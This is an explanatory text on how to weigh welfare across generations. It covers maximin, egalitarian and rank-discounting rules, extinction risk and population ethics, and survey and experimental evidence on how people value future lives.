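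Suppose the present generation has a welfare level of 8 and all later generations have 20. Maximin forbids the present generation to give up 0.1 even if this would add 10 to every later generation. Some defenders of maximin reply that parents care about their children, so saving can raise a parent's own welfare. This permits some saving, but the amount then depends on parental affection, which may not extend much beyond grandchildren.

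### Equal shares

Egalitarian rules can differ greatly in how large a loss they allow. Dubey and Laguzzi (2021) compare several in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams*. Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, a transfer from a better-off generation to a worse-off one is an improvement if nothing is lost on the way and the two do not change places, so (3, 9) ranks above (2, 10). Strong equity favors the stream that is better for whichever generation is worse off in both, so (3, 5) ranks above (2, 10), although the richer generation loses five units for every one the poorer generation gains. Dubey and Laguzzi show that in an endless future with four or more possible welfare levels, no scoring formula can treat all generations alike and also reward infinitely many transfers of the kind strong equity favors.

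A simple formula for two generations, with a the lower welfare and b the higher, is

W = (a + b) ÷ 2 − λ(b − a) ÷ 2.

The first term is the average, and the second is a penalty for the gap. Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection applies to the penalty, because the penalty shrinks when the richer generation becomes poorer, even if nobody gains. Moving from (5, 8) to (5, 5) therefore counts as an improvement in one respect. An egalitarian can answer that average welfare matters too. With λ at 0.35, that move lowers the score from 5.98 to 5, and the formula never recommends levelling down when λ is below 1.

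Rearranging the formula gives the worse-off generation's welfare a weight of (1 + λ) ÷ 2 and the better-off generation's a weight of (1 − λ) ÷ 2. With λ at 0.35, the second weight is about 0.48 times the first. The concern for equality then acts as a discount factor that depends on welfare rank, which is the idea behind rank-discounting.

### Letting neither present nor future dictate

Graciela Chichilnisky took a different route in *An Axiomatic Approach to Sustainable Development* (1996). She called a rule a dictatorship of the present if, once it ranks one stream above another, no change to welfare far enough in the future can reverse the ranking. Discounted sums have this property. A rule that looks only at the very long run is a dictatorship of the future. Her criterion avoids both by mixing a discounted sum with the level at which welfare eventually settles:

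W = θ × (discounted sum) + (1 − θ) × (long-run level).

Moving from the endless welfare stream (10, 2, 2, 2, …) to (8, 3, 3, 3, …) takes 2 units from a rich present generation and gives 1 unit to every later, poorer generation. If generations are 25 years apart and welfare is discounted at 3% a year, the first stream has the higher discounted sum, 11.8 against 10.7. It also ranks higher under Chichilnisky's criterion with θ at 0.5, by 6.91 to 6.87, but the ranking reverses when θ is 0.4.

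Zuber and Asheim object to this kind of result because they think a society should always accept a sacrifice by a richer present generation that benefits all poorer successors, which Chichilnisky's criterion does not guarantee. The criterion's ranking also changes if two generations swap welfare levels. In addition, a planner can often improve a plan by postponing the move to a high long-run level by another generation, so no best plan exists. Geoffrey Heal showed that a best plan can exist if the discount rate in the first part of the formula falls towards zero over time.

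### Rank-discounting

An undiscounted sum can require too much sacrifice from the present generation, and maximin can require too little. Zuber and Asheim wanted a rule that treats generations alike and still weighs the sacrifice against the benefit.

Their rule sorts the generations from worst off to best off and discounts along the sorted list:

W = w[1] + β × w[2] + β² × w[3] + …

Here w[1] is the welfare of the worst-off generation, w[2] that of the next, and β is a factor between 0 and 1.

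Suppose there are two generations and β is 0.478, the discount factor for 25 years at 3%. A policy lowers the first generation's welfare by 1 unit and raises the second's by 2 units. The table compares rank-discounting with an ordinary discounted sum that uses the same factor.

| Change in the stream | Ordinary discounting | Rank-discounting |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 15) to (9, 17) | 17.17 to 17.13: reject | 17.17 to 17.13: reject |
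| (10, 4) to (9, 6) | 11.91 to 11.87: reject | 8.78 to 10.30: accept |

When the later generation is better off, sorting the generations from worst off to best off puts them in date order, so rank-discounting and ordinary discounting give identical scores. Both require a benefit of at least 2.09 units for each unit the first generation gives up. When the later generation is worse off, ordinary discounting still requires 2.09 units, but rank-discounting requires only 0.48. Under rank-discounting, the discount rate on welfare therefore changes from 3% a year to about −3%, although β stays the same.

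Zuber and Asheim also derive a counterpart to the Ramsey rule, with δ now standing for the discount rate that corresponds to β. For two generations, the discount rate on consumption is approximately

δ × (difference in rank ÷ difference in date) + ηg.

If each generation is better off than the one before, the fraction is 1 and rank-discounting gives the usual Ramsey rule. If each is worse off, the fraction is −1. In that case, with δ at 3%, η at 1.25 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, ordinary discounting gives a rate of 1.75% and rank-discounting gives −4.25%. If only one future generation is worse off than the present one, and it comes four generations later, the fraction for that generation is −1/4.

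In this version, δ and η both measure aversion to inequality between generations. Under ordinary discounting, an egalitarian wants a low δ to treat people at different dates fairly, but a high η out of concern for the poor. Under rank-discounting, a more egalitarian society has a higher δ, a higher η, or both, so it discounts more when later people are richer and less when they are poorer. Zuber and Asheim apply this to climate policy. An egalitarian who expects later people to be better off despite climate change should favor Nordhaus's gradual approach, while one who expects them to be worse off should favor strong action immediately.

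The rule gives up some separability to achieve this. Zuber and Asheim think a reasonable person could prefer (1, 4, 5, 5, 5, …) to (2, 2, 5, 5, 5, …) while rejecting (1, 4, 2, 2, 2, …) in favour of (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, …). The first two generations face the same trade in both comparisons, but the second generation, which gains from it, is the second poorest in the first case and the richest in the other. Rank-discounting with β at 0.6 produces both rankings, which no separable rule can do. Zuber and Asheim keep the separability assumption only for streams in which welfare never falls.

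A drawback of dropping separability is that a society may revise its plans without learning anything new. Suppose three generations are at levels 7, 5 and 10, β is 0.478, and a project would take 1 unit from the second generation and give 3 to the third. The first generation ranks between the other two, so the third has rank three, and the project lowers the score from 10.6 to 10.3. When the first generation dies and the planner stops counting it, the third moves up to rank two, and the same project raises the score from 9.8 to 10.2.

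The planner could avoid the reversal by continuing to count the dead, but then today's policy would depend on how well off people were centuries ago. Asheim and Zuber suggest that the planner could instead choose a plan that takes the later changes of mind into account, although it will look second-best from the starting point. The problem did not arise in the two standard growth models they studied.

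More worryingly, when welfare declines over many generations, rank-discounting could require the present generation to give up a great deal for a small benefit to its successors. If the present generation is followed by twelve generations in misery, it ranks thirteenth and its weight is 0.478¹² = 0.00014. The twelve together have more than 13,000 times its weight, whereas an undiscounted sum would give them twelve times its weight. The demand weakens only when the present generation's sacrifices bring it down to the level of the others. When welfare is rising, the rule can instead demand too little. In the growth models, a society with enough capital stops growing and holds consumption constant, and more egalitarian societies stop sooner.

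### When there is nobody left to be badly off

All these comparisons involve streams of equal length, but extinction shortens a stream. For example, a present generation with a welfare level of 8 might face three possible futures: humanity ends with it, two more generations live at 10, or two more generations live at 2. On this scale, a life below 0 is not worth living.

| Rule | (8) | (8, 10, 10) | (8, 2, 2) |
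|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 8 | 28 | 12 |
| Average welfare | 8 | 9.3 | 4 |
| Total above a critical level of 5 | 3 | 13 | −3 |
| Maximin | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Total shortfall below 5 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Rank-discounting, β = 0.478 | 8 | 15.1 | 4.8 |

Under maximin and the sufficiency rule, extinction is no loss even when the alternative is two excellent generations, because people who never exist are not badly off. Both rules also rank extinction above a future in which people are badly off. An egalitarian rule has a similar problem, since there is no inequality between generations if only one exists. Defenders can restrict these rules to comparisons between futures with the same number of generations, but then they need another principle to judge whether extinction is bad.

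A prioritarian total ranks the three futures in the same order as the plain total if f(0) is zero. With the square root as f, the poor future scores 5.7 and extinction 2.8. The average and the critical-level total place extinction between the two longer futures. Chichilnisky's criterion gives no clear ranking, because its second term depends on a long-run level that does not exist once the stream has ended.

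Number-dampened rules lie between average and total welfare. They multiply average welfare by a function that grows more slowly than population, such as the square root of population. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, used these rules in a climate model in which emissions affect the risk of early extinction. Low inequality aversion and a preference for large populations generally favoured the most ambitious policy. Raising inequality aversion reduces the welfare lost by taking consumption from the present generation, but it also reduces the benefit of preventing extinction.

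The same group found in *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023) that immediate action on emissions is warranted under both very low and very high inequality aversion. At those extremes, the preference for large populations hardly affected the optimal limit on emissions. These results are about climate change, and the balance between the two effects could differ for other risks.

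### Rank-discounting when population changes

Ranking populations by total welfare leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Subtracting a critical level above zero from each person's welfare before summing avoids this but leads to the Very Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 5, each life at 4 subtracts 1 from the total, so for any number of people in torment, a large enough population with these good lives is worse.

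Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, trace both conclusions to the assumption that adding more people at the same level can change the score without limit. They subtract a critical level c from each life before discounting by rank. Leaving aside their function that can further reduce the value of high welfare, the score is

W = (w[1] − c) + β × (w[2] − c) + β² × (w[3] − c) + …

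The weights now have a finite sum, which is 1.92 when β is 0.478. If c is 0, any number of lives at 1 scores at most 1.92, while a single life at 8 scores 8. If c is 5, any number of lives at 4 scores at least −1.92, which is better than one life at −10. The formula therefore avoids both conclusions.

The rule violates the principle that adding a life worth living never makes things worse. In the table, with the critical level c set to 0, the future (8, 2, 2) scores less than (8). Adding the two poorer generations moves the generation at 8 to rank three, which reduces its weight to 0.23. A single extra life would need a welfare of at least 4.2 to improve on (8), even though the critical level is zero.

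Asheim and Zuber test their rule against nine conditions from population ethics. It fails only the requirement to approve every added life worth living, though it meets two of the others only with restrictions on how the formula values high welfare. Ranking populations by total welfare fails three of the conditions, and ranking them by average welfare fails five. These counts depend on which conditions Asheim and Zuber chose to include, so they are weak evidence that their rule is better. In their 2016 paper, they show that their rule's failure follows from other attractive requirements. No complete ranking can approve every added life worth living if it also approves Pigou-Dalton transfers, ranks any population of lives worth living above any population of lives not worth living, and limits the effect of sheer numbers.

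The limit on numbers greatly affects how much extinction counts. If all generations are equally well off and β is 0.478, the first two provide 77% of the value of an endless future. Extinction after fifty years then removes at most 23% of the value, however long humanity would otherwise have lasted. With β at 0.99, the first two generations provide only 2%, and extinction removes 98%. Discounting by date at the same factor gives the same percentages, so treating generations impartially does not by itself give the distant future much weight.

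The weights also depend on whether the analyst ranks generations or individual people. If the analyst ranks people and keeps β at 0.478, the three worst-off people have 89% of the weight. Asheim and Zuber prove more generally that as a population is repeatedly copied, the rule's rankings approach those of a rule that puts the worst off first. To spread a factor of 0.478 over 8 billion people, the analyst would have to set β for each person about one part in 11 billion below 1. Nobody has direct intuitions about a number so close to 1, so the analyst would have to choose it by looking at the results.

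### Survival as a duty

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill another 80 million, but only the second would also prevent everything that might have followed. Parfit noted that civilisation is a few thousand years old and that the Earth could remain habitable for at least a billion more years.

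Ranking outcomes by total welfare supports Parfit's answer if future lives would be good, but maximin and the sufficiency rule do not support it. Parfit thought utilitarians would agree with him because of the lost happiness. He thought others would agree because of the lost progress in science, art and morality, a reason that does not require adding up anyone's welfare.

Samuel Scheffler moves further from adding up welfare in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). He imagines that humanity becomes infertile, so that nobody dies early but nobody is born either. Much of what people do, including cancer research, scholarship and building institutions, would then seem pointless to them. Scheffler concludes that people already have strong reasons to want humanity to continue, because much of what they value depends on it, and that they can have these reasons without regarding each extra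 happy life as an improvement. One worry is that the reasons depend on the attachments of people alive now, so a generation that stopped caring would seem to lack them. Scheffler can reply that people could not easily give up such deep attachments, but a planner still could not work out from them how much to spend on reducing the risk of extinction.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argued that people have a duty to act so that genuine human life can continue on Earth, and that no benefit entitles them to gamble with it. Taken literally, a survival-first rule would require spending everything on slightly reducing the risk of extinction, even if that risk were already one in a million. A workable version sets a ceiling, for instance a 0.1% risk per century, and uses some other rule to choose among policies that stay below it. This limits the cost as long as the ceiling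 is achievable. But someone has to choose the ceiling, and the rule assigns no value to reducing the risk further.

### Avoiding catastrophe or sharing the risk

Suppose two generations can each end up at 9 or 1. Under one policy, a coin toss gives both generations 9 or both 1. Under another, the coin decides which generation gets 9 and which gets 1. Each generation has an even chance of getting 9 under either policy. A planner who most wants to avoid a disaster for everybody chooses the second policy, because one generation always gets 9, while a planner who most wants people to share the same fate chooses the first.

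Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, use a formula that can express either preference. They require the planner to respect people's own preferences about independent risks, but not about risks that strike many people together. With impartiality between generations and the assumption that the welfare of the dead does not affect present choices, this leads to

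W = [1 − (1 − εw₀)(1 − εw₁)(1 − εw₂) …] ÷ ε,

or to a plain sum, which is what the formula approaches as ε shrinks to zero. With ε at 0.05, the shared fate scores 7.95 and the divided one 9.55, so the planner avoids catastrophe. With ε at −0.05, the scores are 12.05 and 10.45, and the planner prefers the shared fate. The plain sum gives 10 to both.

No value of ε satisfies both planners, and a concern for equality favours the shared policy. *Discounting, Beyond Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2015) studies rules that first find, for each possible future, the level of welfare that would be just as good if every generation had it. If the rule averages the square roots of welfare, one generation at 9 and another at 1 are together as good as both at 4, so the divided policy is worth 4 for certain. The shared policy has an even chance of leaving everybody at 9 or everybody at 1, so it is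 worth 5 on average. An egalitarian using this rule therefore prefers the shared policy, despite the even chance that everybody ends up at 1.

Wanting to avoid catastrophe also raises the discount rate. Suppose humanity has a constant probability q of surviving from one year to the next, and everyone who exists has the same welfare w. In Bommier and Zuber's formula, with each year treated as a generation, the weight on a small benefit is multiplied by q × (1 − εw) each year. If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1% and εw is 0.02, the discount rate is about 2.1%, of which only 0.1 percentage points come from extinction risk. The rest is there because a distant benefit comes only if humanity has already survived a long time, and a planner who worries most about early disaster gives less weight to making these long histories even better.

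This lets Bommier and Zuber justify a substantial discount rate without favouring earlier generations or assuming an absurdly high risk of extinction. As they point out, a 5% rate based on extinction risk alone would mean that humanity probably disappears within 14 years. But their approach also shrinks the loss from extinction. With the same 0.1% risk and εw at 0.02, humanity's expected future is worth about 48 years of current welfare under their formula, compared with 1,000 under the plain sum. The planner would be indifferent between 28 years for certain and an even chance of 100 years or nothing.

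Ordinary economic behaviour may not reveal which formula a society follows. *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2015) shows that a discounted sum and a product of this kind with no pure time preference can fit the same economy when pollution brings no risk of collapse. Data from periods without that risk would therefore not settle how much to spend on preventing a collapse. Asheim and Zuber's version of rank-discounting for risky futures differs from both formulas. If everyone has the same welfare, it ranks futures only by the expected number of people who will ever live, so it ranks a certain population and a gamble with the same average equally. It also ranks 10 billion people living for 100 years the same as 1 billion living for 1,000.

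In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), Antony Millner examined Martin Weitzman's argument about extreme catastrophes. According to Weitzman, if the probability of a disaster falls slowly enough as its size increases, and welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss is infinite and society should pay almost any price to avoid it. Millner found most objections to this argument unconvincing, but he agreed that the result depends on how welfare is calculated when consumption is close to zero. He also showed that setting a lower limit on each person's welfare does not necessarily solve the problem, because when a planner combines individual values into a social one, society can still treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad even though no individual does.

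He also argued that the usual formulas are badly suited to disasters that change the size of the population, and he proposed one from population ethics that gives catastrophes less weight in the total. Adding up the survivors' welfare shows how such a reduction can arise. If a disaster leaves 1,000 people at −100 each, it scores −100,000. If it kills all but ten of them and leaves those ten at −100, it scores −1,000. As the number of survivors approaches zero, so does the contribution of their misery, and the rest of the loss depends on the value the formula gives to the missing lives.

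## Choices between benefits to different generations: surveys and paid experiments

In late 1990, interviewers telephoned about 1,000 households in Maryland and told each one that the government could fund only one of two pollution-control programmes. One would save lives today, and the other would save a different number of lives in the future. *Discounting Human Lives*, an article for general readers in *Resources*, describes how the researchers used the answers to estimate how many future lives people treated as equal to one life today. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports results from surveys of 3,000 households. The median respondent treated saving six lives in 25 years, or 45 lives in 100 years, as equal to saving one life today.

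A saved life is closer to a unit of welfare than to a unit of consumption, so these answers imply a discount rate on welfare. Equating six lives saved in 25 years with one saved today implies a rate of 7.4% a year, and equating 45 lives in a century with one today implies 3.9%. The implied rate between year 25 and year 100 is only 2.7% a year. Under discounted utilitarianism, the rate is the same at every distance, so someone who asks for six lives after 25 years should ask for 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 after 100 years, but the median respondent asked for 45, about a thirtieth of that.

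The falling rate may partly reflect respondents' doubts about whether the programme will deliver, or whether better medicine will save the later people anyway. Suppose people count any delayed benefit at a third of its promised size, whatever the date, and then discount at a constant 2.7% a year. To match one life saved now, they would ask for about six lives after 25 years and about 45 after a century, just as the median respondent did. These two answers are consistent with a constant δ plus a fixed discount for distrust, but they can't confirm that formula because it has two adjustable numbers.

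Cropper and colleagues also found that people gave less weight to saving older people than younger ones, though the weights were not proportional to remaining years of life. Respondents evidently cared who benefited, but most questions of this type give them little information about who the later beneficiaries are, how long they will live or how well off they will be.

### How the wording changes the answer

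In 2003, Shane Frederick, who studies decision-making, tested how much such results depend on the question. He tested several versions on 401 respondents, and the time preference implied by their answers varied widely. Many versions showed no preference for the present generation over later ones. He argues that each way of asking brings some considerations to mind, such as uncertainty, and suppresses others.

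*Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes one of his versions, in which registered voters and students chose between two programmes that would each save 300 lives. One would save all 300 in the respondent's own generation, and the other would save 100 in that generation, 100 in their children's and 100 in their grandchildren's. Eighty per cent chose the second programme.

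Because the totals are equal, a discounted utilitarian has no reason to prefer the second programme. Anyone who discounts later lives at all, even at 0.1% a year, should pick the first, and anyone with δ at zero should be indifferent. The result counts against the prediction that equal shares have no special appeal, but it is weaker evidence that people value all three generations equally. Someone who counts a grandchild's life at 0.8 of a present one might still reject a programme that gives two generations nothing, and Frederick's question offered no intermediate option, such as 130, 100 and 70.

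The two wordings direct attention to different things, and neither is obviously neutral. The Maryland question asks for an exchange rate and gives a date, which invites respondents to wonder what could go wrong in the meantime. Frederick's question fixes the total, refers to the respondent's own family line and offers an even split alongside complete neglect, which draws attention away from whether the benefits will be delivered and towards fairness.

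*Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) distinguishes discounting one's own future welfare from discounting the welfare of other people who will be alive later. A 40-year-old considering a programme that brings benefits in 25 years may be thinking partly of being 65, so impatience about one's own life can inflate the 7.4% rate. It can hardly explain any discounting between year 25 and year 100, when most of the respondents would be dead.

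SoGive, a group that analyses charities, ran a survey in which the future people were certain to exist and respondents had no personal stake. It asked 502 people in Britain whether it is morally better to save one person today or some number of people "who will exist 500 years from now". The number was 1, 2, 1,000 or 1,000,000. Of the respondents, 91 consistently preferred saving one person today to saving 1,000 later, and 218 consistently preferred saving the 1,000. The remaining answers were evenly balanced, mixed or hard to interpret.

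An exchange rate of 1,000 lives to one over 500 years corresponds to a discount rate of 1.4% a year. The 218 respondents who preferred the later thousand therefore have a lower average annual rate, while the 91 have a higher one. The median Maryland rate of 3.9% over a century, continued for 500 years, would require about 180 million later lives for each life today. This difference probably arises partly because people's discount rates fall a long way over longer periods, and partly because asking what is morally better draws out a different attitude from asking which programme to fund. These surveys cannot separate the two effects.

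The same respondents rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statement that unborn generations are equal in moral importance to people already alive averaged 4.63, and the statement that we should morally prioritise people in need now over those yet to be born averaged 5.02. Most people agreed with both. The two views can be reconciled, for instance by holding that everyone matters equally but duties to the living are stronger. SoGive suspects that survey respondents simply tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement. A survey with only one of these statements could have shown majority support for either side of the debate, depending on which it used.

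### Three policies with the same total

Graham and colleagues based the largest of these surveys on Frederick's question. Between July 2013 and January 2015, interviewers from Britain's national statistics office visited a random sample of households and questioned nearly 10,000 adults. They told respondents that the government could afford only one of the three policies it was considering, which would all cost the same, start the next year and run for 30 years. Some respondents chose between health policies that would save lives, and others between environmental policies that would prevent disastrous floods, which would damage homes, businesses and infrastructure.

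The table gives the benefits to the respondent's own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's, in that order. The units are millions of lives or hundreds of floods.

| Policy | Split | Chose it, lives | Chose it, floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version: A | 3, 2, 1 | 13% | 29% |
| First version: B | 0, 3, 3 | 26% | 26% |
| First version: C | 2, 2, 2 | 54% | 40% |
| Second version: A | 3, 2, 1 | 23% | 32% |
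| Second version: B | 0, 3, 3 | 22% | 21% |
| Second version: C | 1, 2, 3 | 51% | 40% |

Between 5% and 8% of respondents in each survey said that they had no preference.

Graham and colleagues removed the equal split from the second version because, as Graham and White explain in *Does Society Want Policies That Benefit Future Generations?*, people may have picked it because it looked fair, without thinking much about how they weighed the generations. In the second version, support for the policy that favours the respondent's own generation rose from 13% to 23% for lives and from 29% to 32% for floods. The new policy C, which gives most to the grandchildren, attracted almost exactly as many people as the equal split had.

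Every policy in the table has the same total, six million lives or 600 floods. Under a single constant discount rate on those benefits, A is best if later benefits count for less, B is best if they count for more, and all three policies tie if they count the same. C, the equal split, can therefore never be the sole best policy, yet it was the most popular choice in all four surveys. At the 3.5% rate that the Treasury used at the time, A is worth about 1.3 times as much as C and 2.8 times as much as B.

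A rule that gives priority to generations that receive less explains the choices better, but only in the first version. One such rule adds up the square roots of the number of lives saved in each generation, in millions. The equal split scores 4.24, A 4.15 and B 3.46. In the second version, A and C both score 4.15 because they contain the same three numbers in a different order, but more than twice as many people chose C as A when lives were at stake. Explaining that difference requires a mild preference for later generations as well as the reluctance to leave any generation with nothing.

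Respondents may also have chosen C because it was the middle option, rather than for ethical reasons. In both versions, C gives the respondent's own generation less than A and more than B, and people faced with three options often avoid the extremes, whatever the subject. This would explain why replacing an equal split with a very unequal one hardly changed C's popularity. Graham and colleagues varied the order of the policies on the card from month to month, which controls for a habit of choosing the first or last item but not for a preference for the intermediate policy. A version in which the equal split is an extreme option would be a better test.

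The low support for A, which never reached a third of respondents, is harder to explain away, although A also gives something to every generation. Among people without children, 87% rejected it in the first survey about lives and 73% in the second, so devotion to one's own descendants cannot fully explain the result, though it probably plays some part. In the surveys about lives, people who had never had responsibility for a child had higher odds of choosing A than people whose children had grown up. Cropper and colleagues had found the reverse for delays of 25 years or more, with people who had a child at home keener on saving lives today. One difference is that a parent who hears "25 years from now" may think first of protecting the child they have, whereas "your grandchildren's generation" places their family among the future beneficiaries.

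Older respondents were somewhat more likely to choose A in all four surveys. In the first survey about lives, after adjustment for the other characteristics, people in fair or poor health had about 1.5 times the odds of choosing A, and people without qualifications had about 1.7 times the odds.

Support for A was higher in the questions about floods than in those about lives. The flood questions followed the exceptionally wet winter of 2013–14, and vivid memories of it could have shifted answers in either direction. The Ramsey rule also gives a reason to expect the difference. Damage to buildings is largely a loss of consumption, and people who expect their grandchildren to be richer have reason to place less value on a pound spent on repairs for them. Rising incomes don't reduce the value of a grandchild's life in the same way.

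Graham and colleagues did not specify how well off each generation would be, so respondents could divide the benefits but had no way to favour the worst off. An equal division of benefits can still leave welfare very unequal. The survey also cannot test separability, because respondents never faced the same trade-off twice with only a third generation's position changed. The same is true of the other surveys and experiments described here.

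### Putting a price on later lives

Choosing between policies of equal cost requires no sacrifice from the respondent. A further round of the same national survey, in January and February 2016, asked about paying higher taxes. Graham, Jarvis and colleagues (*Willingness to pay for policies to reduce future deaths from climate change*, 2019) told 1,859 adults that climate change might cause 7,000 more deaths a year in the United Kingdom by 2050 and 12,000 more by either 2080 or 2115, with half the sample given each date. They then asked whether the respondent would pay a given amount in extra tax every month for ten years to keep climate-related deaths at their current level.

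Each person heard one amount, chosen at random. The share who agreed to pay fell from 78% at £1 a month to 70% at £2, 60% at £5, 51% at £10 and 46% at £20. Across all amounts, 61% agreed. The median amount people were willing to pay, estimated with a statistical model, was £14.16 a month, or about £1,700 over the ten years. People in the highest income band had about twice the odds of agreeing as those in the lowest. Opinions about climate change mattered more. People who thought its effects were not at all serious had 0.04 times the odds of agreeing as those who thought them extremely serious.

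These figures are evidence that many British adults are willing, at least in principle, to pay something to protect later people. They do not give a discount rate, because the headline percentages combine answers for both dates and the question does not specify how many years of protection the tax would buy. A 25-year-old in 2016 could also expect to be alive in 2050 and at more risk from heat by then, so some respondents may be willing to pay partly to protect themselves.

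Multiplying the price by 20 reduced support by only 32 percentage points, which also casts a little doubt on the answers, since some respondents may have been expressing approval of climate policy rather than considering their budgets. The payments were hypothetical, and people who say yes to £20 a month in an interview may vote against the tax when it appears on their payslip. Hypothetical questions can't identify these people, and they can't easily distinguish people who refuse because they dislike taxes from people who refuse because they place a low value on later lives.

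### Trust in government

*Governing for Future Generations* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2021) mainly examines people's doubts about whether future benefits will be delivered. Such doubts may have inflated the discount rates found in Maryland. The 2019 surveys used online panels and covered 1,084 people in Sweden, 1,298 in Spain, 1,176 in South Korea and 1,165 in China. Graduates were overrepresented in the panels, so comparisons within each country are safer than comparisons between countries.

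Respondents rated how much they cared about the quality of life of people not yet born, how willing they were to lower their own standard of living for them, and how much they trusted their national parliament or congress. They also rated their support for a policy with costs now and benefits later. Some were randomly assigned to consider global warming and others the national debt. Some versions mentioned taxes, spending cuts or research into new technology.

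In all four countries, trust in the legislature predicted support more strongly than concern for later people did. Trust appears to increase support mainly by making people more confident that the policy will work. When Fairbrother and colleagues added that confidence to their statistical model, the link between trust and support shrank by more than 60%. They could not assign trust at random, so it may partly stand in for other attitudes. The survey also included an experiment in which some people rated how much later generations would gain if the government actually reduced warming or debt, and others rated how much they would gain if the government said it was introducing policies to do so. People expected smaller gains from the announcement than from the actual reduction in every country except China.

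People who doubt that a programme will work can appear to care less about future welfare. Two people might both give later welfare full weight, but one thinks a 50-year programme has an 80% chance of working and the other thinks it has a 20% chance. The second would need four times the promised benefit to support the same sacrifice. An analyst who ignored the difference in beliefs would conclude that the second person discounts welfare by an extra 2.8% a year. Fairbrother and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their respondents were less enthusiastic about the future than Graham's, whose British surveys presented the benefits as certain.

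Their other result bears on η, because under the Ramsey rule with a positive η, people who expect later generations to be richer should be less willing to make sacrifices for them. In all four countries, these people were more willing, and they also cared more about later generations. In Sweden, 29% of respondents expected living standards to rise, as did 23% in Spain, 52% in South Korea and 83% in China, so only a minority in the European samples shared economists' usual assumption of steady growth.

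Fairbrother and colleagues suggest that pessimists think their institutions are dysfunctional and do not expect any sacrifice to do much good, so it would be a mistake to infer from the survey that η is negative. A clean test would state how rich later people will be and guarantee that the transfer reaches them. The survey does undermine the idea that an analyst could use a single η, measured in some other setting, to predict how much people will give up for richer or poorer descendants. The Ramsey rule and rank-discounting both recommend larger sacrifices when the future looks worse, as it does with harms such as lock-in into misery, but the people who expect a worse future may be the least willing to make them.

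### Living to see the benefit

Politicians often assume that voters want results within their own lifetimes. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, tested whether they do in an April 2023 survey of 2,405 people in Britain, split almost equally among ages 20–34, 35–54 and 55 or over. Each respondent made eight choices between pairs of life-saving policies. The policies varied at random in cost (£10 million to £500 million), number of British lives saved (500 to 100,000), policy area and delay before the benefits. Half the respondents saw the delay in years. The other half read that the benefits would come within their lifetime, shortly after it or long after it.

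Respondents consistently preferred policies whose benefits came sooner. They were 8 percentage points less likely to choose a policy if its benefit came shortly after their lifetime rather than within it, and 14 points less likely if it came long after. Among the over-55s, a delay of 50 years instead of 10 lowered the chance of choosing a policy by 19 points, and a delay of 100 years lowered it by 32.

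Support kept falling at delays beyond people's expected lifetimes. If people mainly wanted to see the benefit themselves, support should have dropped sharply around the end of their expected lives and changed little on either side. For the youngest group, whose expected lives end between delays of 50 and 65 years, support fell by 4 points over that interval and by 12 points between 65 and 100 years. For the oldest group, support fell by 10 points between 10 and 30 years and by another 9 between 30 and 50, although most of them would be dead at either of the later two delays. The pattern was much the same for parents and non-parents, for left and right, and for people who scored high or low on a measure of impartial concern for others.

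Barnfield concludes that selfishness does not drive the preference for early benefits, and he thinks the most likely cause is uncertainty about distant promises. This agrees with the evidence on trust, though his experiment did not measure trust. The results are less clear on whether the discount rate falls as benefits become more distant. Among the over-55s, each extra year of delay lowered the percentage of choices in favor of an option by about half a point at first and by about a quarter of a point between years 65 and 100. The youngest group showed no such slowing. These percentages are not discount factors, since they also depend on what else varied in each pair of options.

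The number of lives saved mattered more than the date. People much preferred a policy that would save 100,000 lives far in the future to one that would save 500 in their own lifetime. This is only weak evidence that they value future lives highly, because the larger number is 200 times the smaller. If the two benefits were 90 years apart, only someone who discounted lives at more than about 6% a year should choose to save the 500, and most rates in the academic debate are lower than that.

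Having children may lengthen people's time horizons a little. Gazmararian (2024), in *Valuing the Future*, followed the same people over time and compared new parents with otherwise similar individuals. Parenthood raised support for addressing climate change by 4.3 percentage points, and two survey experiments suggested that longer time horizons explain part of the increase.

### Games in which one group can ruin the next

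In paid experiments, participants must give up money to benefit later generations, rather than just state their support. In *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues gave groups of five players a common pool of 100 units, worth real money. Each player could take up to 20. If the group took half the pool or less, the pool refilled and the next group of five played. If the group took more than half, every later group got nothing. Later groups had no way to reward, punish or plead with earlier ones.

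When each player decided alone, the groups almost always destroyed the resource, even though most players did not behave selfishly. A minority took far more than their share, and that was enough to destroy it. For example, if four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60, which is more than the resource can survive.

Hauser's team then let the players vote. Each proposed an amount to take, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. With proposals of 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20, for example, everybody takes 10 and the pool survives. Groups consistently preserved the pool under this rule. The vote restrained the greedy players and reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did. The benefit disappeared when some members of a group could ignore the result.

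The decision rule can greatly change how often the pool survives, even when preferences stay the same. Suppose each player independently has a 70% chance of wanting 10 units and a 30% chance of wanting 20. If they act alone, all five must want 10 for the pool to survive, which happens 17% of the time. If the median decides, at least three must want 10, which happens 84% of the time. An observer who inferred the players' concern for later groups from the state of the pool would reach opposite conclusions about the same people. The same problem affects any argument that infers a society's δ from how much it saves or pollutes.

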